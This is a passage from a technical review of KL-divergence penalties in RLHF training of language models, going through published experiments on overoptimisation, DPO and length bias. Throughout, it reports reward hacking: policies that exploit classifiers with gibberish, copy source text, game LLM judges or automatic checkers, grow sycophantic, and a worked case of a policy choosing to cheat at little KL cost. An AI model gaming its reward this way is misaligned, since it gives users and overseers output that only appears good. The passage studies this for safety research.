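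Excessive repetition almost disappeared. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone as a comparison. The reference model gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. The network had 38 actions to choose from, so the reference model predicted its notes no better than a random guess would. The versions that used the reference model kept higher probabilities through 3 million training steps.

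People who listened to pairs of melodies preferred all three of those versions to the original network. The listening test did not include the network trained on rules alone, so it doesn't show whether the penalty made the melodies more pleasant. The ratings also give a reason to doubt that staying closer to the reference model is better. The version that stayed closest got lower ratings than the other two, and its melodies still contained runs of repeated notes, as the original network's did.

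In a second experiment, the network wrote strings of characters that encode molecules, and the reward favored properties useful in drugs. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the network could exploit this reward by repeating the letter N or writing a long row of Cs, which stands for a chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had more consecutive carbons, than any in the training data. Even then, the final model tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and that the reference model already gave carbon a high probability. Because of that high probability, the KL penalty did little to prevent this exploit.

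### The penalty in training on human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model that they trained on human judgements. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks the policy read an excerpt from a book and continued it for 24 tokens, and people chose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. The policy then trained on this modified reward:

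R = r − β × log( policy(response) / reference(response) )

Here r is the reward model's score. The penalty is the k1 estimator placed in the reward, which is the form that has the correct gradient on average.

Ziegler and colleagues state three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, because the log-ratio contains the log of the policy's own probability, so penalizing it discourages the policy from becoming too predictable. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the two continuation tasks, it is also part of the task definition, since the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the third purpose is directly about natural text, though the second also helps keep text natural if the reward model overrates nonsense.

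Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β grows when the KL divergence is too high, which pulls the policy back, and shrinks when the divergence is too low. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Lambert reports that developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β.

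The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. When the reward models were trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the fine-tuned policy's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment. The printed samples mostly read like ordinary popular fiction. In one, a police officer waves some visitors in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

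The paper's appendix prints nine random continuations from the policy trained for positive sentiment, and seven of them mention a smile. None of the nine from the original model does. Each of the seven is natural on its own, but together they mention smiles more often than a novelist would. This defect shows up only in the distribution of responses, and it was already present at a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

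### What happened without the penalty

The best evidence for the view comes from a version of the sentiment task in which a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews replaced the human judges. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive. Without the penalty, the policy produced the same string for three unrelated excerpts: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

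Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. The policy then produced more varied gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies scored about +8 on average, a score at which the classifier assigns a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

The entropy bonus separates the effects of the penalty's two halves. Thirty nats over 24 tokens is about as much randomness as choosing freely among three or four options for every token, and the policy could reach that level by varying its enthusiastic adverbs. Almost all possible strings are nonsense, so rewarding variety alone doesn't favor coherent text. The other half of the penalty, which rewards text for being probable under the reference model, must have kept the text coherent in the other runs.

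However, the reward in this experiment did not favor coherent text, so the result shows how well the KL penalty keeps text coherent when nothing else in the objective does. The penalty is needed less when the reward already gives nonsense a low score.

Ziegler and colleagues also say that moving the policy further from the reference model brings higher reward but less natural samples. They plot reward against KL divergence but don't report any measure of naturalness alongside it. Their samples at the two extremes fit the claim but don't show how quickly the text gets worse in between.

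### The policy that the penalty aims for

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it explains much of the view's appeal. For a given prompt, the objective is

J = Σ policy(y) × r(y) − β Σ policy(y) × log( policy(y) / reference(y) )

where the sums run over all responses y. Taking −β outside gives

J = −β Σ policy(y) × [ log policy(y) − log reference(y) − r(y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

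optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The last two terms in the bracket are then equal to −log optimum(y) − log Z, and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β × KL(policy || optimum)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the policy equals the optimum. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) gives the same derivation line by line.

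If two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the reference model. This is the strongest theoretical argument that the penalty keeps text natural. If the reward doesn't depend on spelling, grammar or word order, responses that differ only in these ways keep their relative probabilities, so nobody has to define good English.

If two responses have different rewards, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(difference/β). At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e^10, or about 22,026. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that one unit was one standard deviation among the reference model's samples, which is not a large difference. They used β = 0.1 to train models to summarize news articles and β = 0.03 for Reddit posts. At β = 0.03, one unit multiplies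 the odds by about 3 × 10^14.

Even so, gibberish needs extra reward to offset its low probability under the reference model. Suppose a nonsense string has 24 tokens, each with a reference probability of one in a thousand, and all other text gets the same reward as each other. The string's probability is 10^−72, so its log probability is about −166 nats. To make up half of the optimal policy's output, its reward must be higher than that of other text by 166β. That is 16.6 units at β = 0.1, 5 units at β = 0.03, and 0.17 units at β = 0.001, the coefficient in Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Whether the penalty excludes gibberish therefore depends on β and on how much the reward model can overrate nonsense.

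Training usually stops short of the optimum. If rewards under the reference model were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would have a KL divergence of 50 nats from the reference model and an average reward ten standard deviations higher. No real reward model has scores like that, but the calculation shows how weak a penalty β = 0.1 can be on this scale. In the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the estimated optimum after 2 million training samples, and longer training largely closed it. Some of the closeness to the reference model that people credit to the penalty may come from stopping early.

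### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the belief about good text before any feedback. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior, the belief after the evidence. On this reading, the purpose of the penalty is to make training update a model of human text that maximising reward alone would discard.

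Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward, or to several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, so they don't regard it as just a side effect of flawed reward models. One could reply that always giving the best answer would be fine if the reward were perfect, and that anyone who wants variety should reward it. This reply is weaker when the reward is imperfect, because the prior then contains information about good text that the reward lacks.

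They also compare two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning without the penalty led to repetitive, less fluent text in studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks. Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model to match a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gave results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that the penalised method succeeds because it matches a distribution. The first half of this argument is too general now that many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, but it describes the sentiment experiment well.

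The Bayesian reading helps explain why a policy writes bad text. Either the target distribution itself contains bad text, which a better training algorithm cannot fix, or training failed to reach the target, as happens when the penalty has the wrong gradient.

The Bayesian interpretation doesn't specify how much to trust the evidence, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. In the usual kind of reward model, before any rescaling, a one-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response with odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73% of the time. A penalty with β = 1 would change the policy's odds by the same factor. A penalty with β = 0.1 changes them by 2.72 to the tenth power, as if ten independent people had each given evidence of the same strength. Counting one piece of evidence ten times in this way would soon leave the prior with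 little influence.

### Summaries that copy

The same 2019 paper contains the first serious problem for the view. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using the penalty and 60,000 human labels. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The policy's summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, compared with 5% for human-written summaries.

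Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news, partly because copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 from each dataset for the original model. The original model's summaries were plausible but often false. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers probably checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

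The reward favored copying, and the penalty did not prevent it. This is unsurprising because, as with loops, the rest of a sentence becomes probable once the policy has begun to repeat it, so copying adds little KL divergence. The copied text was fluent because people had written it, but someone who asked for a summary would not call the opening of the article a natural response.

One comparison in the paper supports the view. When the policy started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. The policy, like its starting model, summarised as people do. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the starting weights changed too. But labelers preferred the policies that copied more, in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news. The policies that copied less were accurate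 in only 11 of 30 checked summaries on Reddit posts and 20 of 30 on news.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a bug that separated fluency from content more clearly than any of their planned experiments. During training on positive sentiment, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but that the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy was trained toward negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

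If the account is taken literally, the bug reversed both terms, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model and lead to nonsense. The account makes sense if the bug reversed the sign of the combined score and also the sign of the penalty inside it. The penalty's two reversals would then cancel, leaving −r − β × log-ratio.

The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy therefore learned to write only that, even when the excerpt it had to continue was innocent. Labelers kept rating its samples, and the reward model kept learning from those ratings. The researchers were asleep, so they discovered the problem only when training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

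In the formula for the optimum, r became −r and nothing else changed. The penalty worked as intended, since the text was fluent English, but it contains no information about which sign the reward should have. The reference model had trained on books, so it probably gave explicit passages a non-negligible probability. At the usual target of 10 nats, a policy can produce in every response something that the reference model writes once in 22,026 responses.

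### Sentences and plans

A broader version of the view holds that staying near a model that imitates people also keeps behavior unsurprising. The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* raises this possibility. It starts from an old thought experiment about a device that makes any stated outcome happen. A man asks the device to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. According to the post, game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions of this kind, and language models seem to do so less. The post asks whether training methods that limit how far a policy moves are part of the reason.

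On this view, such methods shift probability from bad actions to good ones and change as little else as possible. A model that learns from examples of carrying people out through the front door would then be unlikely to try explosives, even if it expected a high reward, unless similar actions had succeeded before. The contributor adds that strange solutions would be less likely but still possible, and that these methods limit the change in actions, while people really want a small change in outcomes.

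The post's history of training methods supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Several of the methods it lists limit how far each update moves the policy from the one just before it. Many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. Only a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model keeps the policy close to a known-good base.

Someone replied that the penalty mostly works at the level of sentences. It makes random gibberish less likely, and a high enough penalty forces natural-sounding English, but it does little to restrain long-term plans. According to the reply, a policy can still hack its reward, and will write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to the hack.

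The KL divergence covers the whole response, so the penalty applies to an improbable plan as much as to any other equally improbable event. In practice, it discourages gibberish much more than an unusual plan, because a plan may require only one improbable decision, while gibberish is improbable at every token. Suppose the reference model would decide to cheat on a task once in a thousand attempts. For a policy that always cheats, that decision adds 6.9 nats. The next 500 tokens may add almost nothing, because they are what the reference model itself would write after deciding to cheat. Twenty tokens of nonsense, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference model, add 138 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.69 units from the reward for cheating and 13.8 units from the reward for nonsense, so cheating that earns one extra unit still gives a net gain, while nonsense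 almost never does.

### Recent comparisons

Researchers have kept testing the penalty against learned rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a common trade-off in which a per-token penalty can significantly reduce reward hacking but also restricts what the policy can learn. Two papers from 2026 are less favourable to the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or another language model acting as judge. They also note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Their alternative, which does not tie the policy to a reference model, steers training away from solutions where small changes to the policy sharply alter the reward.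 It did better than the penalty in their experiments, so staying close to the reference model is not the only way to keep a policy from exploiting its reward.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) directly tested the penalty and found that it did not help. The reward came from a trained 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first, and a stronger model checked the results. The experiment compared training without a penalty to training with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to the stronger model, the policies showed similar reward hacking at every setting. The paper notes that this agrees with earlier work by Gao and colleagues.

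The penalty may still help in other setups, because rewards have different weaknesses. It should help against a reward model that overrates text the reference model would rarely write. It should help much less against a judge that overrates something fluent and familiar, such as a confident tone. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also measures response quality as judged by a model, and naturalness is only part of that quality.

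Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) give the view some indirect support in *RL's Razor*. They found that how much a model forgets when it learns a new task depends on how far it has moved from its original version, measured as a KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised training with similar performance, because it moved the model less. However, Lambert's lecture gives the divergence in their formula as KL(reference || policy), the opposite direction from the penalty. The result is also about abilities, and a model could keep all of them while its prose became strange.

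Staying close to the reference model can also be a disadvantage. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies rewards from automatic checkers that pass both correct answers and answers that exploit the checker. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's mix of the two, just as it preserves grammar when the reward doesn't measure it. In one setting, ordinary training reduced the exploits by itself, but raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

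## The view that KL divergence only tracks how far optimisation has gone

A second view is that KL divergence measures only how far training has moved the policy, so we can infer little about what the text is like from a value of 10 or 50 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. If that is all it measures, a KL penalty has roughly the same effect as stopping training earlier.

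### Summaries that got worse

The first good evidence came from summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons and penalised the policy for diverging from a model trained on human-written summaries. They gave two of the same purposes for the penalty as Ziegler and colleagues, preserving variety and keeping outputs where the reward model's scores are valid, but did not mention keeping text coherent.

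"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far the reward model could be trusted by training policies with different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, and asking labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward model scores rose.

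The paper prints samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight samples contain a row of three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and some form of the misspelling "thoght wise". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so they are not random gibberish. The policy had found a template that the reward model scored highly and fitted every post into it.

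The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, so a KL divergence of 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, and hardly anyone would expect natural text at that divergence. These experiments can't show whether the penalty does anything besides keep the policy from diverging that far, because β and the KL divergence changed together.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring such a curve precisely takes more human judgements than most groups can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against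 one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n. Best-of-n samples n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without training the policy.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The root is a natural choice because, near the reference model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in log-probabilities, so d grows in proportion to the change. These formulas fitted the gold score:

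best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. A score of zero is the starting policy's average score.

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it is β exp(α/β − 1).

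The formulas also give the point at which optimisation has undone all its gains. For best-of-n, this happens at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning it happens at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. If both methods peaked at 10 nats, best-of-n would be back at the starting score at 40 nats and reinforcement learning at 74.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its good fit at larger n confirmed a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the reference model because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

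Larger proxies made the decline gentler, and more training data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a better score than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. So within one set-up, KL divergence is a good guide to when quality will start to fall.

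Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold score by half a point on average for every proxy point, so it never lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which its scores stop tracking quality. They also assume that large errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors, where large errors are more common, can remove the benefit of optimisation.

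### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning behind these curves without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, but it did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. They liken the effect to early stopping.

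At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold-standard score, which widened the gap between the two. Someone who chose between the runs by proxy score would therefore pick the penalised one and get no improvement in the gold-standard score.

A short calculation shows how a penalty and early stopping can coincide. Suppose the policy learns in small steps, each of which maximises the reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the policy just before it. By the formula for the optimum in the previous section, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. After k steps,

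policy(y) = reference(y) × exp( kηr(y) ) / Z

This is exactly the optimal policy for a penalty towards the original reference model with β = 1/(kη), so stopping sooner is the same as choosing a larger β. Two responses with equal reward keep their relative probabilities throughout this kind of training, so it would preserve good grammar that the reward ignores, even without a penalty towards the original model.

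Real training only approximates these steps. Gao and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They point out that this limit acts as an indirect penalty because it slows drift from the starting policy, and they don't know why it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. If PPO followed the formula exactly, runs with and without the explicit penalty would also have had equal proxy scores at equal KL divergence, but their proxy scores differed.

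Gao and colleagues warn twice that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training. The result also concerns only the gold model's score for overall quality, and two policies with the same score could differ in how natural their text is. The gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty is consistent with either view, because they compared finished runs. Their samples don't show what the unpenalised policy was writing when it passed 10 nats.

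In the 2026 experiment with a language model as judge, reward hacking was similar at every β, which is only partly consistent with Gao and colleagues' result. If the penalty amounts to early stopping, the runs with a larger β should have stopped sooner and shown less reward hacking. The similar levels suggest that the penalty was too weak to constrain the policy, or that the hack needed very little KL divergence.

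Early stopping also works only if someone can tell when to stop. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training language models describes a case where OpenAI could not. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that endorsed almost anything users said. It withdrew the update three days later. The training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had no falling score to use as a signal to stop.

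### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n gives the clearest reason not to read the same number of nats in the same way everywhere. Its KL divergence has a simple formula. For any response, let u be the share of the reference model's samples that score lower. If ties are negligible, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, and has density n × u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n's outputs:

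KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The KL divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both treat it as exact. Suppose the reference model has two equally likely answers. When n is large, best-of-n almost always returns the better one. The true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

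The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n samples are almost certainly all different. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.02 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10^−8. Long open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. For the question "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even when n was about 20. Published curves can therefore overstate how far best-of-n is from the reference model, which makes its trade-off between reward and KL divergence look worse than it is.

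In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, about ten times as high by Lambert's reading of their curves. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal average reward, labelers rated the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although the reinforcement learning policy was further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues likewise found the methods much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

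For natural text, the difference matters even more. Every best-of-n output is a response that the reference model actually wrote, in one of n attempts. If an event has probability q under the reference model, best-of-n can produce it only if at least one of the n samples has it, so its probability is at most 1 − (1 − q)^n, however much the reward model likes it. A trained policy with the same KL divergence has only the much looser event bound to respect:

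| Probability under the reference | Best-of-60,000, at most | Any policy at 10 nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 22,026 | 93% | certain |
| 1 in a million | 5.8% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.006% | 52% |
| 1 in 10^60 | practically never | 7% |

The last row is for a 20-token nonsense string in which each token has a reference probability of one in a thousand. Best-of-60,000 will never produce this string, but a trained policy could write it in 7% of its responses and still have a KL divergence of 10 nats. So readable text from best-of-n at 10 nats is not evidence that a trained policy's text will be readable at the same KL divergence.

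A real sample can still fail to make sense. Gao and colleagues print best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The single unselected sample is a muddled passage about mussels and whether the moisture will hurt the writer's eyes. Best-of-10 gives "A sponge", best-of-100 describes a tornado, and best-of-30,000 describes a pothole. The later answers are fluent and have higher proxy scores, but they no longer solve the riddle in any ordinary way. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores can also differ from human judgment.

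Earlier work had argued that best-of-n is almost optimal in its trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026) stresses that its success also depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward. If the proxy gives high scores to bad text, best-of-n can raise the score efficiently and still produce bad text.

### Large changes for few nats

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL divergence can fail to match how much a policy's behavior has changed. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without raising either score. Over a 500-token answer, a slight shift in the choice between synonyms could add 10 nats that no reader would notice. They also write that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter the policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

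For example, if the reference model refuses half of a certain kind of request, a policy that refuses all of them in the same words has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats on those requests, yet users would notice the change at once. KL divergence is useful for comparing checkpoints of one training run, but much less useful for comparing policies that learned from different rewards or by different methods.

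### Training directly on preferences

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), use neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have ranked, so that the preferred response gets a higher log-ratio than the rejected one. A coefficient β again controls how far the policy tends to move. One might expect this approach to eliminate overoptimisation, since there is no separate reward model to exploit.

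In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. When the constraint was loose, the policies were usually at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other methods, and the smallest model was the most prone.

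Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

The decline probably has a different cause here. DPO compares log-ratios only for responses in its data, so it doesn't directly penalise anything else the policy might write. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. This includes a policy that gives them 50% each, but also one that gives them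 0.1% each and writes the third response, which nobody rated, 99.8% of the time. In small simulations, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The penalty in reinforcement learning would at least count those responses, because it averages over what the policy writes.

### Longer answers

Longer outputs are one of the most common effects of training on preferences, and they show how much a policy can change while still writing ordinary English. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of their larger model's advantage over the supervised baseline. Their larger reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the improved version the higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred that version about three-quarters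 of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets, using PPO with a KL penalty. They also raised the penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. The table gives the average response length in tokens.

| Dataset | Before training | Usual penalty | Tripled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | 120 |
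| Technical questions (Stack) | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 97 |

Tripling the penalty removed most of the growth in length on general questions, but almost none on technical questions or conversations. It also lowered the reward on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the gain in reward remained when they compared only responses of similar length. With the usual penalty, that share was 2% on general questions, 53% on technical questions and 27% on conversations. With the tripled penalty, it was 15%, 57% and 19%. On the last two datasets at least, this looks like early stopping, because the policy moved in much the same direction but not as far.

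A policy can write much longer answers with only a small KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model has a 1 in 100 chance of ending its answer at every token, its answers average 100 tokens. A policy that lowers this chance to 1 in 230 and changes nothing else averages 230 tokens, yet the KL divergence of the whole response is only 0.47 nats. At a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty would be about 0.02 points of reward. Real answers vary less in length than in this example, so lengthening them adds more KL divergence, but still much less than writing 130 tokens of gibberish would.

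A small KL budget may push a policy towards longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its log-ratio better in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the curves but did not prevent the eventual decline.

One of Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggests that the KL penalty improves the text. They replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. With the penalty, the resulting policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators. This was about as good as training with the learned reward. Without the penalty, the figures were 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues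 hypothesise that repetitive padding would have a high KL divergence, so the penalty forced the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

The other view can explain the same figures. On technical questions, responses were about equally long with and without the penalty, and the win rates hardly differed. On the other two datasets, the unpenalised policies produced much longer responses (167 tokens against 118, and 163 against 98), so they had probably moved further from the reference model. To decide between the explanations, people would have to read and compare text from the two kinds of policy at equal KL divergence.

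## The view that a small KL divergence still allows strange behaviour

A third view is that a policy with a small KL divergence may still behave quite unlike its reference model, even if KL divergence tracks how far optimisation has gone. The event bound shows that a few nats allow behaviour that the reference model almost never produces, but it doesn't show why training would lead to such behaviour. Two papers from 2024 each offer a reason. One is that if a few responses have enormous rewards, a policy can gain a great deal of reward by producing them so rarely that the KL divergence hardly changes. The other is that the reference model may be much more likely to produce strange behaviour than the people it imitates.

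### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error in the reward. Their results depend on how quickly extreme values become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. A power law such as t^−3 is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

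Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability t^−3, for every t above 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and one response in a million scores above 100. Now take a policy that moves 0.1% of its responses into the region above one million and leaves the other 99.9% as they were. Its expected reward is at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The reference model reaches that region with probability 10^−18, so the KL divergence is

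0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^−18) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0345 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.034 nats

At β = 0.1, the penalty takes about 0.003 points off a reward of 1,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and compares the results with those for a light-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability e^−t.

| Threshold | Share of responses moved above it | Expected reward, at least | KL with tail t^−3 | KL with tail e^−t |
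|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.034 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.000047 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.054 nats | 1 million nats |

Moving a share c/t of the responses above a reward threshold t raises the expected reward by about c. If the reference model's responses exceed t with probability q, this adds at most about (c/t) × log(1/q) nats of KL divergence. With an exponential tail, log(1/q) is proportional to t, so the t cancels and raising the threshold does not lower this bound. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL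 divergence from the original.

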